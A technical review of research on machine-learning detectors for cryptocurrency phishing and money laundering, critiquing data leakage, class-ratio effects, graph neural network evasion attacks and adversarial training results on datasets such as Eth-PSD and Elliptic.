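The block number and timestamp in Eth-PSD are nearly interchangeable (their correlation is 0.99). Both have a correlation of 0.43 with the phishing label, so phishing payments tend to come later in the data. When Alghuried and Mohaisen trained models on these two features alone, the time of a payment was almost enough to classify it. The decision tree reached an AUC of 0.97, with a precision of 0.91 and a recall of 1.00, and adding the sender and the input data raised its AUC only to 0.98. KNN had an AUC of 0.97 with or without the extra features.

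Alghuried and Mohaisen explain the correlation by saying that phishing tends to come in bursts. That is plausible, but the date of a burst in 2018 doesn't help find one in 2019. Every payment made after the training data ends lies beyond the tree's last time threshold, so the tree's time tests give the same result for all of them. A random split hides this problem because the test payments come from the same bursts as the training payments.

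The Al-Emari set seems to have the same flaw, since the date seems to have predicted phishing better than the value and gas fields did. Before any attack, the forest that probably had only time features found 91% of phishing transactions, while the one that probably had only value, gas limit and gas price found 56%.

### Copies on both sides of the split

Eth-PSD oversampled its 5,448 phishing records to 38,143, about seven copies of each, which raised the phishing share from 6.4% to 32.5%. Oversampling only the training data, after the split, does not harm the test. If oversampling comes before a random 80/20 split, the chance that a phishing record in the test set has no copy in the training set is 0.2⁶, or about one in 16,000.

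KNN with k = 1 then finds an identical phishing record at a distance of zero. With k = 5, the copies alone win the vote about 98% of the time. A tree can also isolate a record that appears several times in its training data. The scores on Eth-PSD fit this explanation. In the time tests, all three models started with a phishing recall of 1.00, but their precision ranged from 0.85 to 0.96. Copying only the phishing records would help the models recognise phishing without helping them recognise benign payments.

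Alghuried and Mohaisen found that duplication affected 33,279 rows, close to the 32,695 copies that the oversampling added. They also report that 98,762 of 113,716 input-data entries (86.85%) overlap, but their chart gives that percentage for the sender addresses, so one of the two has the fields swapped.

Without oversampling, F1 fell by about 18% and AUC by 0.07. The fall in F1 is weaker evidence of memorisation than it looks, because precision depends on how common phishing is:

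precision = pR / [pR + (1 − p)f]

On the oversampled data, the tree's precision of 0.93 and recall of 1.00 imply that it flags 3.6% of benign transactions. If its recall and this false-alarm rate stayed the same while the phishing share of transactions returned to 6.4%, precision would fall to 0.65 and F1 from 0.96 to 0.79. That is also a drop of 18%, and it would occur without any memorisation.

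The fall in AUC is better evidence, since AUC doesn't depend on how common each class is in the test data. Some of the fall could still come from the smaller weight of phishing records in training.

Duplicate rows also affect the attack results. Altered records no longer exactly match their copies in the training data, as in the time tests. The test portion also contains fewer distinct transactions than rows. If its 7,483 phishing rows come from a random split of the oversampled data, they represent about 4,300 distinct transactions. A 24-hour delay shifts every copy of a transaction in the same way, so one evasion can count several times.

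### Detection when crime is rare

Alghuried and Mohaisen surveyed twelve studies, seven of which had substantially changed the ratio of phishing to benign cases. They also ran a decision tree on samples of the CTD account graph to test how well it detects phishing at more realistic ratios. The shares below are calculated from their counts. The ratios in their table are 100 times too small, but the percentages in their text are correct.

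| Accounts in sample | Phishing accounts | Phishing share | AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 103 | 0.34% | 0.88 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| 40,000 | 135 | 0.34% | 0.89 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 50,000 | 161 | 0.32% | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| 100,000 | 276 | 0.28% | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| 300,000 | 559 | 0.19% | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| 500,000 | 729 | 0.15% | 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.16 |

In the largest sample, the tree found about 117 of the 729 phishing accounts and raised about 855 false alarms. Even in this sample, phishing accounts are nearly four times as common as in the full graph, where they make up 0.04% of accounts. If the tree kept the same recall and false-alarm rate on all 2,973,382 accounts in the full graph, it would find about 185 phishing accounts and raise about 5,100 false alarms, so only 3.5% of its flags would be correct.

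The samples differ in more than their class ratio. Alghuried and Mohaisen built them with a random walk that favours well-connected accounts, so the larger samples probably contain more accounts with little history. Changing only the ratio of test cases would not lower AUC, but this difference in accounts could explain why it falls from 0.90 to 0.75.

The ratio of phishing to legitimate payments affects robustness mainly through the alert threshold. If the threshold is fixed, a model's recall is the same however rare phishing is. But a company that gets thousands of false alarms will probably raise the threshold. Phishing payments that scored only slightly above the old threshold will then escape detection unaltered, and others will need smaller changes than before. An evasion rate measured on Eth-PSD, where a third of the payments are phishing, may therefore understate the rate for a detector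 in use.

Low recall can also make an attack look harmless. On the 40,000-account sample, the tree missed 90% of the phishing accounts before any attack, so no attack could lower recall by more than ten percentage points.

### Fields that contain the answer

In the Al-Emari set, the flags for known scam addresses, *from_scam* and *to_scam*, come from the same knowledge as the labels, as do two fields that give each party's category, such as "Phishing" or "Scamming". A decision tree given the flags could separate illicit from benign transactions almost at once, and the categories would identify the type of crime.

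A model that relies mainly on address flags would seem robust to changes in value, gas or time, because it would hardly use them. It would also pass a test that replaced the addresses but kept their flags. But a real offender's new address would have no flag yet, so the model would probably miss the payment.

Alghuried and colleagues list the category flags among their features and merge them into one field, but don't make clear whether the models received the merged field or the original flags. The merged field may have been the label to predict. Their results suggest that the models did not have all this information. The random forest's phishing recall was 0.96 before the rule-based attack, although the categories should have allowed 1.00. After the attack, it labelled 325 phishing transactions benign, which intact flags should have prevented. However, gaps in the flags or changes to them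 could also explain these results.

### What Elliptic's features contain

The company Elliptic protected its intellectual property by not publishing what the features in its Bitcoin dataset mean, and it rescaled them to hide their original values. In *The Enemy of Reproducibility is Opacity*, Šafář, Pluskal and colleagues (2026) worked out what more than 90% of the features mean. They estimated the original scale from the gaps between values, compared the results with public Bitcoin data, and identified every transaction in the dataset.

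Šafář and colleagues found that only the first 21 of the 94 features Elliptic describes as local to the transaction are local. The others summarise the history of the addresses involved, such as the total received, the balance and the time between first and last use. Elliptic calculated these values as of block 575,059. The dataset's last transactions are in block 487,975, from October 2017, so the features include about 20 months of later activity, which a detector working at the time of the payment could not have used.

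Address totals link the training and test data, because every transaction that involves a given address includes the same totals. The usual split by time does not remove this link. Outsiders also cannot check the labels, because Elliptic has not released the list of real-world entities behind them.

Anonymised features are a particular problem for robustness tests because a researcher who changes one by 0.1 can't tell whether this means a slightly larger fee or an impossible change to an address's future activity. Šafář and colleagues' definitions of the features make it possible to check, but past experiments on the anonymised features did not have them.

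### Recognising the sender

*The Shape of Money Laundering* (2024) introduced Elliptic2, a dataset in which the task is to label small groups of connected nodes as suspicious or licit. Each node is a cluster of addresses that probably belong to one owner. The final receiver is always licit, so a group's label depends on whether its money came from an illicit or a licit source.

*Who Sent It or How It Moved?* (Uddin, 2026) tests whether models learn laundering patterns from this dataset or just recognise senders. It measures performance by PR-AUC, the area under a curve of precision against recall. Random guessing would score about 0.023, the share of cases that are suspicious.

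Uddin first built a lookup table with no machine learning. It records how often each sender's groups were suspicious in the training data, then scores a test group by its most suspicious sender. On the standard random split, the table scored 0.954, against 0.975 for boosted trees with 456 features. In 91% of the suspicious test groups, at least one sender also had a suspicious group in the training data.

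The next test kept groups that shared a sender on the same side of the split. It ignored links through 179 very busy services, which would have joined almost all the groups. The boosted trees fell to 0.746 and the lookup to 0.413. Boosted trees without sender information fell from 0.619 to 0.186, so the flow of money inside a group helps only a little in identifying new criminals.

Uddin ran no evasion attacks, but the results suggest that rerouting money within a group would probably have little effect on the performance of a model that mostly recognises the sender. The model would then look robust. Changing the sender might reduce its performance sharply, but neither result would measure how well the model detects laundering.

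Holding out senders can create a new shortcut. Large licit services tend to appear in both the training and test sets, while criminal senders appear in only one, so a classifier can treat an unfamiliar sender as a sign of crime. The share of unfamiliar senders alone scored 0.462. In a stricter split, no suspicious test group had a familiar sender, yet the lookup still scored 0.866 because it gave familiar licit services lower scores than unknown senders.

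Elliptic++ gave a different result. Its transaction labels also depend on the sender, but it identifies senders by address, and many Bitcoin addresses appear only once or a few times. In the random split, 47% of test transactions had a sending address seen in training. A model using only the sender's past labels scored 0.340, compared with 0.986 for one using all transaction features. Adding the sender's history to the full model raised its score by less than 0.004. When Uddin held out sending addresses, the local features still scored 0.883 on average.

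Uddin concludes that the sender shortcut is negligible in Elliptic++. This is convincing for remembered labels but less so for the features, because Uddin treats the local features as containing no address information. Šafář and colleagues found that most of these features summarise addresses, including their later activity. The 0.883 score therefore probably overstates how much can be learned from the transaction alone. Uddin also did not group the addresses by owner, and doing so could make the shortcut stronger.

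### Random splits, later data and new senders

The table compares how the best-known features and models performed under different splits. The first two rows come from Uddin's audit. The third comes from *Revisiting Elliptic++ for Bitcoin Forensics* (Liang, Trimborn and van Giersbergen, 2026), which used the dataset's original split by position in the file.

| Data and model | Measure | Original or random split | Split by time | Split by sender |
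|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elliptic2 groups, boosted trees | PR-AUC | 0.975 | not tested | 0.746 |
| Elliptic++ transactions, boosted trees | PR-AUC | 0.986 | 0.808 | 0.892 |
| Elliptic++ addresses, random forest | F1 | 0.846 | 0.257 | not tested |

Liang and colleagues reconstructed the 55 address features from the Bitcoin ledger, matching the published values for at least 99.9% of labelled addresses. They then trained on addresses first seen by 18 March 2017 and tested on those that appeared later. The forest's recall fell from 0.787 to 0.196 and its precision from 0.916 to 0.381, although the illicit share was almost the same in both periods. Logistic regression's F1 rose from 0.110 to 0.288, which was higher than the forest's.

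Next they recalculated the features of training addresses to exclude activity after the cut-off. The forest's F1 was then 0.291, a small change given how much its scores varied between runs. The recalculation changed the features of only 1.45% of training addresses, so the original split caused most of the inflated performance.

Part of the explanation may be the same date shortcut as in Eth-PSD. The address features that Elmougy and Liu created include the blocks in which an address was first and last active. With the original split, the forest could learn which blocks contained many illicit addresses. The labels may also contribute, because every address in an illicit transaction is labeled illicit, and addresses from the same transaction can have similar features. If one is in the training set and another is in the test set, they act somewhat like copies. Liang and colleagues did not test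 either effect separately.

A lower score on later data can also reflect a real change in crime. Uddin notes that models do poorly on Elliptic after a dark market closed during the test period. Results can also be unstable when the data is split by sender. For Elliptic++ transactions, the full model scored between 0.974 and 0.981 in three of Uddin's five runs but only 0.775 and 0.750 in the other two, so one split is not enough.

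Alghuried and Mohaisen did not separate their Ethereum data by time or by phishing campaign. They argue that such methods don't apply because the dataset is "static and retrospective", with every transaction already final. They also wanted to keep their results comparable with earlier studies and to avoid leakage by keeping transactions independent.

This argument holds for live evasion tests, which need a running system, but not for splits by time. Elliptic is just as static, and researchers have split it by time since its release, while Eth-PSD has a timestamp in every row. Comparability is a good reason to report a random split as well, but not to leave out the split by time. The claim of independence is also hard to reconcile with seven copies of each phishing record.

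A better reason not to split Eth-PSD by date would be that its phishing cases come in bursts, so some cut-off dates might leave too few cases on one side. Trying several dates would show whether this is a problem. If none worked, researchers could not use the dataset to measure how well a detector finds later phishing, or how much an attack reduces that ability.

Alghuried and Mohaisen could also have split the data by sender, since their phishing label depends on the sender, as in Elliptic2. They report 3,464 recurring sender addresses across 83,209 rows, an average of 24 rows each, though oversampling accounts for some of the repetition. New senders hurt performance only slightly in their own address test, but the dates stayed the same, and dates alone were enough for high recall. A fair test on new senders would therefore also need later transactions.

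## Graph neural networks and changes to who pays whom

The trees, forests and KNN models in the Ethereum experiments classify each payment from its own row, so changing one payment at prediction time doesn't affect the labels of the others. When a graph neural network scores an account, it also uses the accounts around it, so an offender can change the score by changing who pays whom, even if the account's own features stay the same. Researchers call this a structural attack.

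### Message passing between three accounts

A GNN moves information along payments in rounds, a process known as message passing. Maganti (2026), in *When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability*, gives a general formula for one round, which in slightly shorter form is:

hᵥ′ = ψ(hᵥ, ⊕ φ(hᵥ, hᵤ, eᵥᵤ))

hᵥ is the list of numbers that currently describes account v, and eᵥᵤ holds the details of its payment to or from a neighbour u. The function φ turns each neighbour's numbers into a message. The symbol ⊕ stands for a way of combining the messages from all neighbours, such as an average, and ψ uses the result to update v.

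Suppose A has paid B, and B has paid C. Each account starts with a number from 0 (oldest) to 1 (newest). In each round, every account replaces its number with the average of its own number and the mean of its neighbours' numbers. After two rounds, the detector flags any account above 0.45.

| Account | Start | After one round | After two rounds | After two rounds, if A pays C instead of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
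| A | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.475 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.0 | 0.10 | 0.225 | 0.30 |

C has never dealt with A, but by the second round C's number includes some of A's newness, passed on through B. If A pays C instead, A's final number drops below the threshold and the detector misses A, even though A is just as new. Receiving the payment also raises C's number by a third.

A model that classifies transactions usually combines the numbers of the two accounts with the payment's own features. If it only averaged the two accounts' numbers, the result for the payment from B to C would fall from 0.29 to 0.25 even though nobody changed that payment. Rerouting a payment can therefore hide one account or transaction and expose another, and a test that checks only the rerouted payment would miss this.

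### How a structural attack searches

A survey, *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), states the attacker's problem as:

maximise L(f(G′)) over all G′ in B(G, Δ)

G is the original network, and B(G, Δ) contains every network that the attacker can reach with changes of size Δ or less. The problem is the same as Kireev and colleagues', except that the attacker changes a whole network instead of one row. According to the survey, a real adversary may not be free to rewrite arbitrary links. On a public ledger, offenders can redirect or add payments from their own accounts, but they can't erase confirmed payments or sign payments for anyone else.

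Most earlier attacks represent the network as an adjacency matrix, which has one entry for each pair of accounts. This merges repeated payments between two accounts and loses much of the information in a ledger. In *Effective Illicit Account Detection on Large Cryptocurrency MultiGraphs*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2024) model Bitcoin and Ethereum as multigraphs, networks in which every payment keeps its own link. They represent a Bitcoin transaction as one link from each sender to each receiver. A transaction with three senders and two receivers therefore makes six links, and replacing one receiver changes three of them, so an attack budget counted in links differs from one counted in transactions.

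Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues at Delft University of Technology developed an attack for multigraphs in *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis*. They use an incidence matrix, with a row for each account and a column for each payment. The sender's entry is −1 and the receiver's is 1. If A pays B twice and B pays C once, the matrix is:

| | Payment 1 | Payment 2 | Payment 3 |
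|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Redirecting the second payment to C changes only the second column. The attacker may change the receiver of at most Δ payments, but not the senders, amounts, times or total number of payments.

A payment is either redirected to a new receiver or not, so a gradient method cannot change it in small steps. Heijmans and colleagues therefore give each payment a probability of being redirected. If that probability is 0.4 for the second payment, its column becomes −1 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.4 for C. In a larger network, a second set of probabilities would divide the 0.4 among all the possible new receivers. A small change in a probability makes a small change in the model's loss, so the attack can follow the gradient. After each step, it adjusts the probabilities so that they sum to at most Δ. Finally, it uses them to draw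 25 or 50 networks in which each payment has a single receiver, and keeps the one that does the most damage.

Scoring every possible receiver for every payment takes too much memory. The smallest of the bank datasets has about 5.1 million payments and 515,000 accounts, or 2.6 trillion combinations. The practical version therefore works on a limited block of payments and receivers, and regularly replaces the least promising half of the payments.

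Redirecting payments can also create or break short cycles, such as A paying B and B paying A, or money going from A to B to C and back to A. A monitor that counts these cycles might detect the change. If M is a matrix with a 1 wherever one account has paid another, the number of two-account cycles is the trace of M² (the sum of its diagonal) divided by 2, and the number of three-account cycles is the trace of M³ divided by 3. Heijmans and colleagues discourage changes to these counts, without forbidding them, by adding a penalty that grows with the square of the change in each count.

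At a budget of 10% of payments, a small penalty greatly reduced the change in the counts and raised the model's score under attack by less than one percentage point compared with no penalty. Heavier penalties weakened the attack without reducing the change in the counts much further. A monitor that tracked other statistics could still detect the changes.

### Synthetic patterns

The first experiments use artificial networks of 8,192 accounts and about 49,000 payments. A GNN called Multi-GIN predicts which of 11 patterns each account belongs to. These include cycles of two to six accounts and "scatter-gather", in which money spreads out through several accounts and comes together again. The main score is macro PR-AUC, the unweighted average of the PR-AUCs for the 11 patterns.

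With 10% of payments redirected, macro PR-AUC fell from 99% to 80%. PR-AUC for cycles of five and six accounts dropped from nearly perfect to below 60%. Redirecting the same number of payments at random did less damage to almost every pattern. Two of the 11 patterns depend on an account's outgoing payments, which hardly change when only the receivers are changed. If those two stayed at 99%, the other nine averaged about 76%.

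Some of this loss may come from correct predictions rather than evasion. Redirecting one payment can break a five-account cycle, and a model that then detects no cycle is right about the new network. Heijmans and colleagues keep the original labels in their formula for the attack and don't describe recalculating them for the altered networks. Keeping the original label is correct for a laundering payment, which is still laundering after it is rerouted, but not for a cycle that the change has broken.

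Heijmans and colleagues then trained new models adversarially, attacking the current model at each training step and updating it on the altered network. These models were about 88% accurate under the same 10% attack and still close to 99% accurate on unaltered networks. The attack budget used in training made little difference, and even 0.5% gave most of the benefit. Removing the cycle penalty from both training and testing didn't reduce the gain. The defence recovered only about two fifths of the 19 points lost, so the paper's statement that it "recovers the accuracy lost under attack" is too strong for this experiment.

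### Simulated bank transfers

The second set of experiments uses a money-laundering benchmark from IBM that simulates bank transfers, so it provides only indirect evidence about blockchains. The model classifies each transaction. About one transaction in 1,000 is illicit in one of the two main datasets, and about one in 2,000 in the other.

The attacker in these tests can redirect only illicit transactions, and only to accounts that take part in at least one illicit transaction. Heijmans and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the whole trained model, the transaction network and all the labels. They also assume that one attacker can use every criminal account. The larger test set of illicit payments has 1,611 transactions and 6,357 criminal accounts, and those accounts probably belong to many groups that don't cooperate.

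The budget is now a share of the illicit transactions instead of all transactions. The largest budget, 50%, is about 800 payments in that test set, or roughly 0.1% of all transactions in it. The 10% budget on the synthetic networks was far larger relative to the size of the network, so the two sets of results shouldn't be compared directly.

The losses below are relative, so a loss of 20% would lower a PR-AUC from 0.60 to 0.48. Multi-PNA is a second GNN that combines the messages from each node's neighbours in several ways at once.

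| Payments the attacker can redirect | Model and data | Budget | Loss, random redirection | Loss, learned attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit, to criminal accounts | Multi-GIN, both datasets | 50% of illicit | much smaller | up to 20% |
| Illicit, to criminal accounts | Multi-PNA, more illicit cases | 50% of illicit | 2% | 3% |
| Illicit, to criminal accounts | Multi-PNA, fewer illicit cases | 50% of illicit | 4% | 24% |
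| Any, to any account | Multi-GIN, four datasets | 10% of all | 19–64% | 39–70% |

For Multi-GIN, the loss stayed under 5% for budgets up to 5%, so the attacker had to reroute a substantial share of the illicit payments to do much harm. The last row describes an attacker who can redirect strangers' payments, which no launderer can do. Much of the damage there comes from disturbing the network at random, and reporting only that row would greatly overstate the danger.

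Adversarial training worked better here than on the synthetic patterns. Multi-GIN trained with a 20% attack budget lost about as much performance under a 50% attack as the undefended model lost to random redirection. The drop was no larger at a 50% budget than at 20%, and PR-AUC on unaltered data didn't suffer. Training with a 10% budget protected the model less. Adversarial training against the unrealistic attacker, however, lowered PR-AUC on unaltered data by 2.0 to 6.5 points, and on two datasets the defended model was worse than the undefended one until the attack budget exceeded 2%.

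Heijmans and colleagues trained only one model of each kind on each dataset. They repeated the attack three times but not the training, so their results don't show how much the outcome would vary between training runs. They point out that a model hardened against redirected payments may remain vulnerable to changes in amounts or times.

A ledger would constrain this attack in some ways and make it easier in others. If A's payment goes to C instead of B, B may not have enough money for its next payment, but the experiment leaves that payment in place. Ethereum would reject it if B's balance were too low. On Bitcoin, each transaction spends the outputs of earlier ones, so redirecting an output would also mean changing every later transaction that spent it. But offenders can also create new accounts on a ledger at almost no cost, and this attack can't add any.

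### Attacks on Ethereum data

Frankart and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on blockchains, because their attack adds valid transactions instead of editing links. They collected 633,244 Ethereum transactions among 30,231 addresses and used each GNN's gradients to guide which transactions to add. When several accounts work together, the attack concentrates on those most likely to expose the group.

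The successful attacks on GATv2 took only two or three transactions and cost a negligible amount compared with the proceeds of the fraud. GraphSAGE resisted most attacks and also detected fraud well, with an F1 of 0.905. GATv2 learns how much attention to give each neighbour, while GraphSAGE combines a sample of neighbours. Frankart and colleagues suggest that sampling makes the decision boundary more stable. This is plausible, since a new neighbour added to ten others makes up only one eleventh of a plain average but could receive half of the attention in GATv2.

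Comparing accuracy wouldn't necessarily reveal this difference. *R-NTN* reports an F1 of 0.84 for both models on another set of Ethereum accounts, without any attack.

Adversarial training improved GNNs that learn how to combine information from neighbouring nodes by up to 53.6%, but it made sampling-based models less robust. Its success on Multi-GIN therefore can't be assumed to hold for other GNNs.

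In *TEGDetector*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2021) also used real Ethereum data, training and testing a phishing detector on 1,000 phishing addresses and 1,000 normal ones. The detector splits the transactions around an address into ten time slices, runs message passing within each slice, and learns how much weight to give each slice.

A phishing address usually takes part in more than 90% of the transactions in its local network. Chen and colleagues added random transactions between the other addresses until this share fell to as little as 20%. TEGDetector's accuracy dropped by 13.5 percentage points to 83%, while they report declines of 25–50% for earlier detectors.

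An average local network had 1,692 transactions, so lowering the phisher's share from 90% to 20% would take about 5,900 more. Most of the accounts that would have to send them belong to other people, and the phisher can't sign transactions for those accounts. The test therefore measures how well the detector works with heavy noise around an address more than it measures what an offender could do.

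The design also favoured TEGDetector, because the added transactions went into only half of the time slices and the model can give more weight to the others. A version without learned weights lost 21.25 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage applies when phishers can't add transactions in every period.

In the second test, the detector's own gradient determined where to add transactions. TEGDetector's precision, recall and F1 all stayed above 85%. Its largest loss of precision was 9.02%, compared with 8.91% for the version without learned weights and 10.08% and 11.41% for two earlier GNNs. Most of TEGDetector's advantage in precision disappeared, but the earlier GNNs did worse on other measures, with recall falling to 79% for one and F1 to 73% for the other. The two tests added different numbers of transactions, so the smaller losses in the second don't mean that gradient-guided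 attacks are weaker than random ones.

The inputs have a more basic problem. Chen and colleagues write that they give each address two attributes, which record whether its label is phishing or normal. Taken literally, this means the inputs include the label the detector is meant to predict, and adding transactions wouldn't remove it. The detector merges the attributes of hundreds of addresses before classifying, which could explain why it doesn't score 100%. Unless the label of the address under test was hidden, the 83% may be a poor measure of how well TEGDetector would recognise a new phisher.

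### What "robust" means in R-NTN

The R in *R-NTN* stands for "robust", which refers to handling data in which phishing accounts are rare and to working with less data. The method's tests include neither an attacker nor added noise. *R-NTN* calculates features from an account's behaviour and its place in the network, then passes them to XGBoost rather than using a GNN.

The robustness test repeats the comparison with 60% and 30% of the data. *R-NTN*'s F1 rose from 0.924 on the full data to 0.926 on 60% and 0.943 on 30%, while most of the other methods got worse. Improving with less data is unusual, and the paper doesn't explain it. The smaller samples may, for example, have been easier to classify.

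Its introduction also states that some of the features can get past the camouflage that phishing accounts use, but no experiment tests this by adding camouflage.

### The gap for Bitcoin

Few studies have attacked blockchain GNNs. Choi, Kim and Whang say the same of GNN fraud detectors in general, and they simulate attacks by fraud gangs only in spam reviews, fake news and insurance. The main recent exception for Ethereum is the work of Frankart and colleagues. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have run a comparable attack on GNNs trained on the Elliptic Bitcoin data.

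Two studies from 2026 change Elliptic's network without modelling an attacker. *A Systematic Evaluation Protocol of Graph-Derived Signals for Tabular Machine Learning* removes 25% or 50% of the links at random and recalculates the features that depend on them. This tests how well a model performs when data is missing.

When Maganti randomly shuffled the links between Elliptic transactions, GraphSAGE's F1 rose from 0.290 to 0.380. Removing every link instead raised it only to 0.316. Maganti's explanation is that illicit transactions mostly have licit neighbours, so message passing makes them look more licit. A structural attack on this model could therefore seem harmless or even helpful, but that would only show that the model uses the network badly.

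The shuffling result probably doesn't apply to GraphSAGE at its best. In another experiment, Maganti trained it in two ways. The F1 was 0.294 when training included the test period's network and 0.689 when it didn't. The paper describes the shuffling test as using the second method, but the starting score of 0.290 matches the first. Shuffling might well hurt the stronger model. A random forest that didn't use message passing reached 0.821.

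The same mixing of illicit and licit neighbours could make some defences less effective. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* describes a defence that gives less weight to links between dissimilar accounts, because attacks tend to add such links. But Ding and colleagues note that illicit accounts can be closely connected to normal ones. On a ledger, the defence might therefore discount payments from victims to a phisher, which are the evidence a detector needs.

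Anyone who attacks a GNN on Elliptic also has to account for the 72 features that summarise each transaction's neighbours. If a tester redirects a payment but leaves those features unchanged, the model still receives a summary of the old network. The test could then overstate how robust the model would be if the payment had really gone elsewhere.

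## Adversarial training as a defence

Adversarial training fits a model to perturbed examples that carry their correct labels. In its full form, the defender chooses the model's parameters θ to solve this problem:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ max ℓ(f(x′; θ), y) over x′ in F(x, y) with c(x, x′) ≤ ε ]

The part in brackets is the attacker's problem, with the same loss, feasible set and budget as before. For each training transaction, the attacker looks for the version x′ within these limits that causes the highest loss. The defender then looks for the parameters θ that minimise the average of these losses. Researchers call this a min-max objective. The worst x′ can change whenever θ does, so following the formula means repeating the attack at every training step. Multi-GIN's adversarial training worked this way.

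A method that takes less computation is to attack a finished model, add the altered rows to the training data and train once more. Alghuried and colleagues did this with their Ethereum classifiers. The added rows are worst cases only for the old model, which can make the defence look much better than it is.

Suppose the training data holds four phishing payments of 1.00, 1.20, 1.90 and 1.95 ether and four benign ones of 2.05, 2.35, 3.00 and 4.00 ether. A decision tree with a single test sets its threshold at 2.00 ether and labels anything above it benign. An offender who can add up to 0.20 ether to a payment can raise the two larger phishing payments to 2.01 ether, so the tree labels them benign. The defender adds these two altered payments to the training data, labelled as phishing, and retrains, which moves the threshold to 2.03 ether. The old attack now fails, so a tester who reuses it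 measures a recall of 1.00. But if the offender sends 2.04 ether instead, recall falls back to 0.50.

### Retraining on the Ethereum datasets

On Eth-PSD, Alghuried and colleagues altered timestamps and values, merged the altered rows with the originals and retrained all three models. For KNN, retraining just means storing more examples. Each table cell gives accuracy after retraining, followed by phishing recall before and after retraining.

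| Change to the test data | Random forest | Decision tree | KNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time, 24 hours later | 0.98; 0.86 → 1.00 | 0.98; 0.88 → 1.00 | 0.94; 0.62 → 1.00 |
| Value, uniform | 0.99; 0.02 → 1.00 | 0.98; 0.02 → 1.00 | 0.98; 0.98 → 1.00 |

The published results for value list 7,483 benign and 15,989 phishing transactions. The dataset has these counts the other way round, so the class labels in the results are swapped. The figures above correct this. The reversed counts also support making the same correction to the value results from before retraining.

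Performance recovers almost completely after retraining. Phishing recall is 1.00 for every model after every time shift, and the forest flags 7,661 transactions after the uniform value change, up from 119 before retraining. Alghuried and colleagues conclude that adversarial training is highly effective, but the design of the test allows a less encouraging explanation.

The paper describes an 80–20 split, which would leave about 4,694 of the 23,472 rows for testing, but the results cover all 23,472. If these rows are the whole dataset, about 18,800 of them were also used for training. If they are the test portion of the larger oversampled dataset, as seems more likely, nearly every phishing row still has copies in the training data. In both cases, a phishing payment shifted by 24 hours probably has an exact copy in the training data, with the same shift and the correct label. KNN would find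 that copy at a distance of zero, so the test would measure memorisation more than resistance to attack.

KNN's scores on unaltered data fit this explanation. In the value test, its accuracy rose from 0.96 to 0.98 after retraining, although the value changes had never harmed it. If a test row was also in the training data, retraining would have added slightly altered copies of it as near neighbours, all voting for its label.

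The tests also use the same kinds of change as the training. Alghuried and colleagues report no delay longer than a day and no adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the defence. They also don't report retraining against new addresses, although replacing the receiver had cut the forest's recall to about half.

### The FGSM results

For the Al-Emari set, they retrained the models on FGSM examples and report accuracies of 0.99 for the random forest and decision tree and 0.98 for KNN. Each model's figure is the same for benign, phishing and scam detection. They describe this as a rise from 0.01 for the random forest's phishing detection. But that 0.01 was the share of all transactions that the forest labelled phishing after the rule-based attack, so the comparison mixes two measures and two attacks.

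KNN's error rates are inconsistent with a phishing accuracy of 0.98. It labelled 61 of the 629 phishing transactions (9.70%) as benign and 51 (8.11%) as scams, which leaves a recall of 0.82. Adding its errors on the other classes gives roughly 216 mistakes in 14,250 transactions, or an overall accuracy of 98.5%. The 0.98 is therefore almost certainly overall accuracy, which barely reflects performance on so small a class.

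The next table compares recall under FGSM before and after retraining. The figures after retraining come from the published error rates, assuming these rates describe the attacked data. The forest's figures before retraining come from the group's 2024 conference paper, which gives them more exactly.

| | Random forest | Decision tree | KNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing recall | 0.477 → 1.00 | 0.75 → 0.98 | 0 → 0.82 |
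| Scam recall | 0.767 → 1.00 | 0.30 → 1.00 | 0 → 0.96 |
| Phishing labelled benign after retraining | 0 | 11 | 61 |

These are large gains, and the test set here is the right size for an 80–20 split. In the attack on scams, the forest labelled 30 phishing transactions as scams, although the text claims it made no errors.

KNN's result is hard to explain as robustness. Before retraining, it found only 41% of the phishing transactions in unaltered data, yet afterwards it found 82% of them under attack. A defence normally aims only to preserve the recall a model already has. The altered phishing rows may have given phishing more votes among the nearest neighbours, and altered versions of the test rows may also have entered the training data. The paper does not include a comparison with a KNN trained on the same number of extra, unattacked phishing rows, which would help to separate these effects.

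### The same method on other data

Yang and colleagues tested one-off retraining on nine datasets, none of them from a blockchain. They attacked each training point once, added the resulting examples to the training data, retrained the model and attacked it again. They scored the defence by dividing the average distance to an adversarial example after retraining by the average distance before, so a score above 1 means the defence helped.

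Adversarial training made KNN worse on eight of the nine datasets, both with k = 1 and with k = 3. It hardly changed random forests, which scored from 0.87 to 1.19. Single trees did better, with scores from 0.85 to 2.36. These results are hard to reconcile with the near-perfect recovery on Ethereum, unless the Ethereum tests were much easier.

Adding adversarial examples to the training set can make KNN less robust. With k = 1, suppose a phishing example lies at 0.40 on a rescaled feature and a benign one at 0.60. The boundary is at 0.50, so each can move 0.10 before its predicted label flips. An attack on both classes produces a phishing row at 0.51 and a benign row at 0.49. After the defender adds these rows to the training set, the boundary nearest the original phishing example is at 0.445, halfway to the new benign row. The two original examples can now each move only 0.045.

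If the defender attacks only the phishing example, no benign row is added at 0.49. The boundary moves to 0.555, and the phishing example can move 0.155 before crossing it, instead of 0.10. Yang and colleagues averaged over both classes, so their results may understate what KNN could gain when only phishers attack. Alghuried and colleagues generally altered both classes.

Simonetto and colleagues retrained models on feasible examples from MoEvA2, their genetic algorithm, and then ran a new search against each retrained model. They gave the attack four times the perturbation limit used for the defence. The table shows how often the search succeeded against random forests. The third row shows results for a defence that adds features, which the next paragraph explains.

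| Defence | Loans | Botnet traffic | Malware | Phishing URLs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.51% | 5.41% | 39.30% | 31.89% |
| Retraining | 3.90% | 4.67% | 37.69% | 22.14% |
| Added features | 19.73% | 6.63% | 28.52% | 20.99% |
| Both | 0.77% | 4.67% | 28.98% | 15.94% |

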